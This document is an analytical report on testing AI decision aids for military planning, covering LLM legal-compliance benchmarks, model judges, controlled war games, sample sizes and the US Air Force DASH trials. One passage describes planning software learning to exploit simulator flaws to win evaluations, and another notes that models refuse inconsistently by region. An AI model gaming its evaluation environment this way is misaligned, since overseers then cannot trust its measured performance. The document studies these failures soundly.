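Models that overlooked constraints also broke more of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from not noticing the rule. Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgement. GPT-5.4 refused more than twice as often as Claude but followed the constraints less often when it answered. The three closed commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence. A military staff therefore could not rely on refusals as a safeguard in every region.

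Poor information lowered scores more. Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 with the full briefing to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of it, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports cut the score to 0.48. Models often picked one report and ignored the conflict, or resorted to comparing troop numbers when other facts were missing. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because military staff may not know which facts are missing and the plan can sound as confident as before.

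The researchers also ran the small models on a laptop, as a unit without a reliable network might. Compressing a model's parameters lets it run on a weaker computer, but Llama 3.2's compliance then fell from 31% to 7.5%. Approval of a full-size model therefore shouldn't extend to its compressed copy. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across five models. All five improved, so the effect is probably real, but it is small for a safeguard that the researchers call "highly effective" in their abstract.

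A good score on this benchmark does not yet show that a model would give a staff good advice. The model answers once, without anyone questioning the plan or a lawyer correcting it. Li and colleagues accept that they had to simplify the scenarios and say the benchmark tests basic decision-making and legal compliance, not full military competence. The tactical grade also relies partly on an answer key, because experts decided which targets deserved priority. An unusual plan could lose points for departing from their list even if it would have worked.

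### When a model marks the answers

Because people cannot easily grade thousands of plans, Li's team had three military law experts turn legal principles into checklists, which language models then applied to each plan. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also among the models being tested. They decided legal questions by majority vote.

Using competing models as judges can bias the grades, because earlier research has found that models tend to favour their own text. The checklist and the vote limit this bias but cannot rule it out. Testers can avoid it by using judges from outside the competition and by checking a sample of grades with human experts.

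Li and colleagues checked their judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. Five candidate judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklist, and 71.1% without it. But the published percentages imply that the sample held 13 lawful decisions and 14 violations, and that DeepSeek missed three of the violations, Claude two and GPT-5.4 one. Errors of this size could easily outweigh the 3.5-point gap between the two best models in the benchmark.

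Wargamers have dealt with a similar problem for two centuries, because umpires have to rule on moves that have no correct result. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies their experience to language models that act as judges. It distinguishes four methods of adjudication: applying fixed rules, having a judge adjust the result the rules give, letting a judge decide freely, and taking the median of the rulings from a panel of judges.

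Epstein compared them on 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about an AI security incident. Players gave each action a stated chance of success, from which the rules calculated a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated chance in %) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

An action with a stated 60% chance has a target of 9. The rules also add a modifier to the roll for the arguments on each side. In one case the die showed 10 and the rules added 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, deciding freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

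The experiment kept every roll fixed and ran the same judge again. When Claude Opus 5 adjusted a target given by the rules, a second run changed 2.9% of the outcomes. When it set the target itself, a second run changed 15.9%. Gemini's figures were 6.1% and 13.5%. Replacing one judge with the other changed about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same judge, and that difference is uncertain because there were only nine games. For these two judges, the amount of freedom the judge had mattered more than the choice of model.

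An overall score can hide these changes. The panel reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes under the fixed rules, but because reversals went both ways, the number of successes rose by only eight. One of the exercise's conclusions depended on 15 rulings, and its count changed whenever a judge ran again. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one repeat run, in one of the nine games. Wide disagreement among the panel's members did not predict which outcomes would change, and no member ever used the option to answer "not sure".

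Epstein proposes publishing an adjudication statement with every evaluation that uses a model as judge. The statement would specify how much freedom the judge had, the exact model and software, and the text of the grading rules. It would also report how far judges agreed, how much of the score depended on them, the results of a human check, how many rulings each conclusion rests on, and how often the same judge rules differently on a second run. A program should check whatever can be checked mechanically, such as whether a plan uses more aircraft than the unit has, so that the judge has less to decide.

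The proposal is sensible and would take few resources, apart from the human check. The experiment behind it is narrower, using one exercise from Epstein's own project and measuring only whether rulings change. It has no human rulings for comparison, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would look perfectly stable. Epstein acknowledges this, and adds that nobody has yet shown that grading written work behaves the same way as ruling on these moves.

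### Mystic Depot

A headquarters that wants to use a new model cannot wait for a university to publish a paper on it. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a system for testing newly released models, called Mystic Depot, and gave companies until 24 March to respond. Peck reports that the system would accept models from any contractor and give none a systematic advantage.

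The request is for tools to break a complex capability into smaller tasks testers can measure, and to define a good score for each. For planning advice, these tasks might include spotting that two reports conflict or leaving protected buildings off a target list. The testing system should also simulate failing networks and automatically send the model hostile prompts. A model could pass every small task and still combine the results into a bad plan, so testers would have to judge whole plans as well.

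The most useful requirement for advice, as for the launcher detector, is to test people and the model both separately and together. The model's behaviour as a player in a crisis matters less if officers reject its reckless recommendations every time. But if they accept one when a deadline is close, a test of the model alone has missed the main risk.

Such comparisons take people a lot of time. Software could run 100 planning problems 20 times each overnight, but an officer who spent ten minutes on each of the 2,000 answers would need more than 330 hours. In a practical test, language models would grade every answer against a checklist, and officers would grade a random sample plus every answer on which those models disagreed. The random sample is essential because the grading models may all make the same mistake, and officers who checked only disagreements would miss it.

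## Using war games to test a decision aid

A war game can show what officers do with a model's plan while an enemy is reacting to them, because the players have to choose and an opponent then responds. Grading the plan against a checklist can't show this.

### Running a game with AI and testing AI in a game

Much of the recent military interest in AI and war games concerns software that helps run the game by writing the scenario, playing the enemy or adjudicating moves. Such software could make games faster and cheaper, but even an excellent game run this way does not show whether commanders should rely on a planning aid. To find that out, testers have to keep the game the same and compare players' decisions with and without the aid.

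Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a large American research laboratory, set up GenWar Lab to bring language models into war games. In one of the lab's tools, GenWar TTX, AI agents act as advisers and enemy leaders in discussion-based games for senior officials. In another, GenWar Sim, players describe their moves in ordinary language and the software turns them into runs of AFSIM, a physics-based combat simulator. The lab's staff hope to run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. They also want to explore how AI agents behave in complex scenarios, which is a kind of test of the agents themselves. But to learn whether the AI advisers help anyone, they would need some teams to play without them.

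A game can also test an AI opponent. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), an off-the-shelf AI system led Russia in a simulated Arctic crisis against NATO defence attachés. NSI found that the system behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the players, but was poor at modelling leaders' psychology and the friction inside institutions. This weakness also affects tests of decision aids, because an aid that forecasts enemy moves will look better against an unusually orderly enemy. Games played by models alone, like Payne's simulated nuclear crises, include no officers.

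### Designing a controlled game

The test starts with a decision that the aid is meant to improve. For example, the aid might advise a brigade staff on where to send its reserve as an enemy attack develops, and each team in the game might face ten such decisions. Before play begins, experienced officers write down the criteria for a sound choice in each case, given what the players will know then. Grading by outcome would reward luck, since a good choice can fail on a bad roll of the dice.

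The players should be planners who would use the aid in their jobs, with the usual amount of training. Reddie (2024), in a lecture on war gaming, lists the difference between elite and non-elite players among the field's open questions, so results from students may not hold for experienced staffs. The organisers randomly assign teams to play with or without the aid, and give both groups the same reports, maps and time. If the aided teams also had a better map, nobody could tell whether the map or the aid's advice had helped them.

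Testers then insert known errors into the advice, such as a route over a bridge that an earlier report listed as destroyed. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) used a related design in a much simpler map-based game. Some players had no help, while others had an aid of high, medium or low accuracy, and 435 people played 1,305 games in total. For the brigade staffs, testers might plant errors in two of the ten recommendations. These invented results are for 26 teams in each group:

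| Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions, all ten problems | 50% | 70% |
| Sound decisions, eight problems with correct advice | 50% | 80% |
| Sound decisions, two problems with planted errors | 50% | 31% |
| Planted errors caught | – | 21 of 52 |
| Planted errors accepted | – | 31 of 52 |
| Average time per decision | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |

The aid helps overall, but when it is wrong, teams do worse than those with no advice. The overall figure also depends on how many errors the testers planted. If the aid were wrong on 5% of real problems, about 78% of its users' decisions would be sound. If it were wrong on about 60%, they would do no better than teams without it. Testers therefore have to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately, and estimate the real error rate from other tests.

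The people who grade the decisions must not know which teams had help. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe how to arrange this, using their evaluation of CADET, a US Army tool that expanded an outline plan into a detailed schedule. They added spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations to some computer-made plans so that they looked human, and tidied some human plans until they looked machine-made. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans without knowing where they came from, and no officer saw two plans for the same scenario.

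On a scale of 1 to 10, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET worked much faster "without loss of quality". The speed is impressive, since each plan took about 25 minutes of a person's time once the outline was in the computer. The claim about quality is too strong, because with only 36 reviews, split about evenly between the two kinds of plan, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.3 points. CADET's plans could have been a full point worse. The disguise was also imperfect. Some officers strongly disliked CADET's more detailed plans, apparently because they thought a human staff had wasted its time on them.

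### The RAID experiments

The opposing team should not know who has the aid, because knowing might change how that team plays. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took this precaution when it tested RAID, a program that predicted enemy moves in city fighting and recommended responses. RAID relied on game theory rather than a modern learned model, but the same test design would work for a learned model.

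*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. A commander played each scenario twice, once with the decision aid RAID and once with a staff of four experts. The two games were several days apart and their order varied, to reduce the effect of learning. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents, moved freely, and afterwards could not tell which kind of opponent they had faced. The score combined mission progress with casualties on both sides.

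Commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. An aid no better than the staff would do at least that well about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 and the staff 72.3, a difference that Ownby and Kott describe as significant at 81%, well short of the usual 95%. If the standard deviation of 10 points they report is for the differences within pairs, they would have needed nearly 80 pairs, rather than the nine they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size. Still, matching four experienced people was a good result, and it was the goal DARPA had set.

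The experiments did not test whether commanders could spot bad advice, because the rules required them to follow RAID's general recommendations. Both sides also knew the position of every unit. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes harder games in which each side typically knew about only 20 to 25% of the opposing force at the start. In these games, 60% of RAID's estimates of enemy positions were within 76 metres of the true positions, while the same share of the staff's estimates were within 115 metres. This is better evidence that RAID could work with incomplete information, though it concerns the accuracy of the estimates and not the commander's decisions.

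### How many teams a comparison needs

Suppose unaided teams make sound decisions 50% of the time, and the headquarters would adopt the aid if it raised that to 70%. The first figure has to come from a pilot game or from earlier trials, such as the US Air Force's DASH experiments with human and machine planners. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

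n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 90.2

Rounded up, each group needs 91 decisions if they are all independent. But ten decisions by one team are not independent, because the same officers, whether able or careless, make all of them. If decisions within a team have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect (the factor by which the sample must grow) is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about 255 decisions, which takes 26 teams. With four planners in a team, the two groups together would need 208 officers.

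| Rise to detect | Independent decisions per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 108 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 26 |
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 11 |

Longer games only slightly reduce the number of teams needed. Even with hundreds of decisions per team, the test would need about 18 teams in each group. If the correlation between decisions by the same team were 0.5, a test with ten decisions per team would need about 50 teams in each group.

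Careless grading also increases the number of teams needed. If graders misjudged 15% of decisions at random, a true rise from 50% to 70% would look like a rise from 50% to 64%, and the test would need about 54 teams in each group instead of 26. Writing clear grading criteria costs much less than adding 28 teams to each group.

The number of teams needed to test the planted errors has to be calculated separately, because each team sees only two of them. Showing that bad advice lowers the share of sound decisions from 50% to 30% would take about 55 teams in each group. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports an unusually large game, with 214 experts, but they formed only 48 teams. The researchers divided the teams at random by whether a fictional AI weapon had high or low accuracy, and by how well its crew was trained. That left about 24 teams for each level of accuracy, and each team made only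 two moves.

Testers need fewer teams if each one plays both with and without the aid, as in the RAID experiments, because differences in skill between teams then affect the comparison much less. The two scenarios must be about equally hard but different enough that players can't reuse their answers. Half the teams should play with the aid first.

### Why professional games are small, and what they can find

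Professional games rarely have close to 52 teams. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes a game that compared the choices of two friendly teams. In an earlier experiment at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers used the planning software CADET and another team had no planning software. The teams' plans were similar in quality, but with only one team in each condition, nobody could separate the effect of the software from the talent of the officers.

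War games need many people who have other work to do. Testing a single commander's decisions in a RAID game with a human staff occupied at least 20 people for about two hours, including the insurgent players, the operators and the people collecting data. Each experiment of 20 to 30 games took about four weeks, including preparation. *WarMatrix*, a 2026 U.S. Air Force presentation, puts the time to execute a traditional large war game at 12 to 18 months. Sponsors also usually want to explore a problem, and they can learn more from one rich scenario than from 52 repetitions of a simple one.

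A small war game is good at exposing faults. If a confusing display would mislead 40% of teams, there is a 92% chance that it will mislead at least one of five. Observers can then ask the players what they thought the display meant. They can also see whether anyone has the authority to overrule the aid, whether its advice arrives after the order has gone out, and whether two sections of the staff are reading different versions of the plan. Testers need only one clear case to know that such a fault exists, although they can't tell from a small game how common it is.

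*Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal account from the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a war game in which an AI umpire ruled that a friendly battalion would keep 75% of its strength against a larger defending force. The staff thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they learned that the ruling assumed full air and artillery support, while they had unconsciously assumed that support would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the battalion kept 55% of its strength.

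The account, written by an instructor and students, concludes that the umpire's original logic was sound. The reruns show only that the umpire's rulings moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, and the 75% figure could still be wrong. But the staff had found a hidden assumption in its own plan, and finding it did not require a control group.

### Three recent games

Three military organisations have published accounts of games that prominently used AI. The games tested ways of running or assisting a war game, and none of the accounts describes a controlled test of whether AI advice improves commanders' decisions.

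At the same staff college on 12 November 2025, 32 officers in two groups fought an imaginary war in the Indo-Pacific, and a language model on the Army's Vantage data platform adjudicated their moves. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students of the college, reports that the officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams using manual methods completed one or two. The wording suggests that nine was the total for both groups. If so, each group was about two to five times as fast as a manual team, and the article's claim of a fivefold gain is at the top of that range.

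The officers also "identified 40% more risks and branches" than the manual teams, branches being alternative ways the operation could develop. On one turn, the model usefully identified a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed. But the account omits how many risks either group found and whether anyone checked that they were real, and a language model can easily produce a longer list. Senior observers compared the final plans to those of experienced headquarters, but the account doesn't mention blind grading or random assignment.

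The officers repeatedly corrected the model, for instance when it underestimated enemy missile salvoes, which is evidence that trained users can catch some errors. Nobody had planted errors, so there is no way to know how many the officers missed. The manual teams' battles were also adjudicated differently, so their results are hard to compare.

In Small Wars Journal's other account, detailed prompts consistently skewed the AI umpire's rulings in favour of friendly forces, while shorter ones gave results that the staff found more realistic. If an aid helped teams to write longer orders, it might look useful simply because such an umpire's rulings favoured length.

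NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. Its staff assessed how well language models could adjudicate rules, help players, run one side and generate scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI first played a complete game alone, and told a coherent story but had "critical procedural failures". When people joined in, it was good at teaching the rules but weaker at carrying out moves accurately. It followed the rules much better after the staff gave them to it in a more structured format.

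The description of failure modes is fair and the improvement is plausible, but the centre published no count of rule violations, so readers can't tell how often the final version broke the rules. The players had also had more practice by the last phase, which may explain some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the new format, the staff could have run both formats on the same moves.

The US Air Force's GE 26 game was much larger. It brought together more than 150 people for two weeks, ending on 27 March 2026, according to *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Participants used WarMatrix, a platform that connects planning tools with simulators, and completed more than six moves, each representing 24 hours of war. The Air Force called the event an "initial operating concept test" of WarMatrix and said human judgement remained central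 to planning and adjudication.

The published results concern scale and speed. The Air Force claims in its slides that WarMatrix cut the time to develop war games and operational plans by 70 to 80%, but does not state what the comparison was. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that the service had been looking for simulations 10,000 times faster than real time, fast enough to simulate a 24-hour move in under nine seconds. The Air Force has published no error rate for WarMatrix and no comparison with a group that played without it, so GE 26 is evidence that a large staff can use the platform but provides little evidence about the quality of their decisions.

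### Whether a war game can be evidence

Some political scientists want war games to be run as experiments, with many repetitions and random assignment. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, complain that the "guild-like communities" around war gaming have often resisted advances in social science. An article in Lawfare, an online national security publication, argues that researchers must compare games with and without a decision aid to learn whether it makes nuclear escalation more likely, because a single game can't separate the software's effect from everything else that happened.

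Supporters also argue that games fill a gap between simulations, which leave out human decisions, and surveys, in which nobody faces an opponent. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that competition engages players and leads them to behave more as they would in real life. It accepts that every game must trade off realism, engagement and analytical usefulness.

Many traditional wargamers treat each game as a single case, shaped by its particular players, umpire and scenario, and value it for what the players thought and learned. Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance*, describe war games as immersive "thought experiments". Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work Epstein summarises, argues that the reasoning behind players' decisions is worth more than the decisions themselves. He also regards the umpire as the dominant player, because the umpire controls the reality that everyone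 else sees. Researchers who count decisions from such a game could mistake the umpire's habits for data.

The Pentagon analyst Jon Compton called for drastic reform of American war gaming. In *Rolling the Iron Dice*, Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019) thought some of his criticism was misdirected, but they agreed with him that games should be part of a cycle with other research. For example, if an aid failed in a single exploratory game, testers could then build that failure into a controlled game.

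Repeating a game doesn't make it realistic. In a review for ISSF, an international security forum, Tecott points out that games may be more realistic than surveys but still not realistic enough to support claims about the real world. If a game leaves out fatigue, running it with 52 teams won't show how fatigue affects their decisions. A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, quoted by Epstein, warns of the game that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker", and a large sample could make that deception more convincing.

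The experimenters have the better argument for testing an aid, because testers need to know whether the aid changes decisions, not how a war would go. Random assignment can show whether it changed decisions in the game. How well that result applies to war depends on whether the game included the conditions in which the aid is likely to fail. The first RAID experiments had no hidden enemies, so running more pairs could not have shown how well the program coped with them.

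### When an aid learns the simulator's flaws

Developers often tune a planning aid by running it through thousands of simulated battles and rewarding the plans that win. If artillery in the simulator never runs out of shells, the aid may learn to recommend constant bombardment, which wins simulated battles but would fail in a real one once the shells ran out.

Human players exploit loopholes too, but software can play far more games. DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020, used this ability deliberately. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), AI systems searched simulations for imbalances and exploitable rules, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders might overlook. A win rate alone doesn't show whether the software found a good new tactic or exploited a programming mistake.

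The problem is worst when the same simulator is also used to measure performance in the test, because a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator will then count as a success. RAID's developers studied both sides' tactics in the Army simulator later used to measure RAID's performance. This does not show that RAID exploited any flaw, but its good scores would be more convincing if they had come from a simulator that the developers had never used. The same problem could arise with newer tools. WarMatrix, whose development plan includes AI-generated courses of action, uses AFSIM to determine the results of engagements, and GenWar Sim also runs on AFSIM. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that GenWar Lab's staff are already showing officials how tools built for simulated use can support planning in their own organisations.

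Testers can withhold one simulator from the developer, just as they withhold test images. If an aid's plans win 80% of battles in the developer's simulator but 55% in the withheld one, the testers should look for a flaw in the developer's simulator that the aid has learned to exploit. They can also change one assumption at a time, such as the supply of shells or the speed of repairs, to see which change makes the winning plans fail. Both simulators may share the same mistake, so experienced officers should also examine why the winning plans work. A logistics officer, for example, would probably notice within minutes if a plan relied on an endless supply of shells.

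## Testing in exercises and field experiments

In a war game, players receive each report when the organisers hand it to them. In an exercise, reports travel over the radios and networks that the staff would use in war, so a report may arrive an hour late or not at all. The staff also works for days on little sleep, and a tired officer may miss a bad route that he or she would have caught when rested.

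An exercise also includes the headquarters' existing procedures, so it can reveal delays that a test of the software alone would miss. Suppose a staff takes 16 minutes to plan a strike and another 40 to get approval from the legal adviser and the commander. Software that produces the plan in eight seconds makes planning 120 times faster, but it only cuts the whole process from 56 minutes to about 40.

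In field experiments, which come between war games and exercises, real operators use prototype software in a simulated battle, without most of their usual equipment. The best known are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in Las Vegas, where battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, test tools that software teams build in about two weeks. The trials are led by the team developing the Air Force's future command network, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). Most of the published figures come from that team's officers, so they are a sponsor's claims and not independent findings.

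### DASH 1

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the fullest account of the first trial, held in April 2025. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the squadron's parent wing. The task was to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. Four companies and a team of military coders built the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them.

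The battle managers first went through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. The ABMS team's leader said that average decision time fell sevenfold with the software, which responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

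Comparing the same people with and without the tools is a sound design, but they always used the tools second. Practice therefore probably contributed to the gain, but it is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster on its own. The claim about errors is harder to judge. An assessment team compared the runs, but Henley does not say who decided whether a solution was valid, or give the number of crews, the number of problems or either error rate. Error rates that are on par could both be 5% or both be 40%.

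### DASH 2

The second trial, in July 2025, had a narrower task: choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. This can be slow work. A captain who took part said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that one task might need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Six companies and the squadron's own coders built tools that ranked the options, and Air Force battle managers tested the tools in 45-minute simulations.

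The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was on a par with humans in accuracy. Days later, Major General Robert Claude of the ABMS team told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, an error that can go unnoticed until someone checks the weather against the sensor.

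The two accounts are compatible, because people's plans also fail. But the same error rate has different consequences when machines produce far more plans than people do. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones, and checking them all in an hour would allow 0.6 seconds for each.

Battle managers would look mainly at the top of the ranked list, so how often the first-ranked option works matters much more than the share of all 6,000 options that work. The Air Force has published only the overall rate. It also said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this company's rate from 70% to more than 90%. To confirm this forecast, the developers would have to make the fix and run the tool on new problems.

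The test conditions also favoured the software. Developers often sat beside the battle managers and improved their tools after each run. Even so, the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. A human performance unit collected data on the operators, but the accounts leave out who judged accuracy and how often the humans made errors.

### DASH 3

In the third trial, in September 2025, the tools had to propose complete courses of action. For a bomber's attack, a tool might have to propose several routes, each with its own refuelling, intelligence and jamming support. Six companies and a squadron team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship.

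Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations, but Henley does not say how many outputs they inspected, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

Colonel John Ohlund, who now led the ABMS team, acknowledged the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training to solve in one hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data,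 but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What the 97-to-48 comparison supports

Chance is probably not the main problem. If the percentages are ordinary shares rounded to whole numbers, the judges must have assessed at least 29 machine plans and 21 human ones. If the plans are independent, the 95% intervals at these minimum sample sizes are 83% to 99% for the machine (28 sound plans out of 29) and 28% to 68% for people (10 out of 21), which do not overlap. But many of the plans may have addressed the same few problems, which would make the intervals wider.

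A more important difference is that the 97% is the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The Air Force did not publish the other six scores. If those tools averaged 50%, the average for all seven would be about 57%, nine points better than people. A headquarters can reasonably buy the best tool, but it should first retest it on new problems, because part of its lead may have been luck.

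The human figure is also a poor guide to how well experienced planners do their normal work. The same people might produce sound plans 80% of the time for the airstrikes they practise every month. The comparison is still useful for the unfamiliar problems that war brings, since the test problems were new to the software too, but it can't give a commander a general human baseline for judging the tool.

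The scoring is the least clear part. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Nobody has published the judges' names, their criteria, how often they disagreed, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Pooling the plans into one percentage can also hide failures. Suppose a tool produces 96 sound variants of one easy airstrike and one plan for each of four harder problems, and three of those four are bad. The tool scores 97% but fails on three of the five problems.

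The comparison is also between machines and people, although the Air Force intends them to work together. A lieutenant who took part described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. A more useful test would measure how good the plans were after operators like her had corrected them, and how long the corrections took.

In a fair rerun, the organisers would freeze the software before the test and keep the developers out of the room. Crews would face both familiar and unfamiliar problems, and half of the crews would start with the tools. Judges from outside the programme would grade plans in a common format against criteria written in advance, without knowing who or what had produced them.

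The Air Force would then publish the number of crews, problems and plans. For every tool, it would report how often the first-ranked plan was sound and how many problems had no sound plan. It would also report the quality of the plans that crews finally chose, how often the judges disagreed, and how many hours developers spent preparing data. The Air Force asked for the companies in DASH 2 not to be named, and labels such as "tool A" would keep them anonymous. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the counts, since the trials were unclassified.

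### The combined trial of May 2026

The earlier trials tested one task at a time. In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in a trial called MASH. The first tool proposed what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons for doing it, and the third added the support needed to carry it out. Each simulation combined software from different teams, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

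Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and none can correct another's mistake, then only 73% of the final plans will be sound. Even at 97% each, the figure is 91%. Testers therefore need to test the whole chain, even if the tools scored well in earlier trials.

Six companies and the squadron's coders built the tools, and Space Force personnel joined the Air Force battle managers. Four allied nations sent observers. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the operators also served as expert evaluators, with developers sitting behind them. This arrangement helps find faults quickly, but it is a poor way to grade the finished product because people who have spent two weeks improving a tool are no longer neutral judges of it.

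One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had had a week's practice, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. The laboratory's leader for the trial saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week, but Henley gives no figure for either. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends resembled the earlier results.

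The Air Force announced another DASH trial in September 2026. Its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run, which is a useful test because a change can forbid a plan while the staff is still working on it. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software also assessed each run in real time, so companies could see immediately how their tools had affected the process. The announcement included no performance figures.

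### Why the speed claims differ

Press reports have described the software as seven, 16 or even 400 times faster than people. These figures measure different things.

| Claim | Trial | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times faster | DASH 1 | Average time for people to decide, with and without tools |
| 16 times faster | DASH 2 | Time to make recommendations |
| 30 times more | DASH 2 | Number of options, not speed |
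| 400 times faster | DASH 2 | Plans produced per second |
| Up to 90% faster | DASH 3 | Time to make recommendations |
| 5 or 6 times more | MASH | Tasks that one team completed in about an hour |

A reporter calculated the figure of 400 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), using Claude's statement that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds. People therefore took 320 seconds per plan and the software took 0.8, making it 400 times faster. If a battle manager needs only one good list of options, the relevant comparison is 16 minutes against eight seconds, a ratio of 120.

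Ohlund's figure of 16 is harder to explain. A sixteenfold gain on 16 minutes would leave one minute, not eight seconds. He may have included the time people spent reading and choosing, or he may have started from a different baseline, since one airman put the human time at about ten minutes. The DASH 3 figures are not entirely consistent either. If "up to 90% faster" means a tenth of the time, the software would have taken nearly two minutes instead of 19, but Ohlund also said that it took less than one.

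The figures for people working with the tools, from DASH 1 and MASH, are between five and seven. They are the best guide to what a headquarters might gain, because someone still has to read the options and choose. But they cover only the generation of courses of action, which according to Breaking Defense is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If every step took equally long, software that did this one instantly would shorten the process by about 8%.

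### Capstone, Scarlet Dragon and NATO's exercise

The squadron that hosts DASH also runs capstone events, which test tools that are closer to entering service. Capstone 2025, held in November of that year, used parts of the Maven Smart System for five days with participants from all the main US services, Britain and Canada. Henley explains in *Capstone 2025* that each day used the same scenario, targets and orders, but the organisers made conditions harder by adding bad weather, lost aircraft and enemy reactions, so operators had to replan. The tools generated over 300 solutions and tracked more than 500 assets.

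Keeping the scenario fixed helps testers see when a tool starts to fail, but operators learn the scenario too. At Capstone, they adjusted one tool, Maverick, after noticing errors in its targeting recommendations, and its advice then became more accurate. The adjustment may have improved the tool in general or only for those targets. A sixth day with new targets could have shown which. The organisers could also have repeated the first day's easy conditions at the end, to measure how much the operators had gained from practice.

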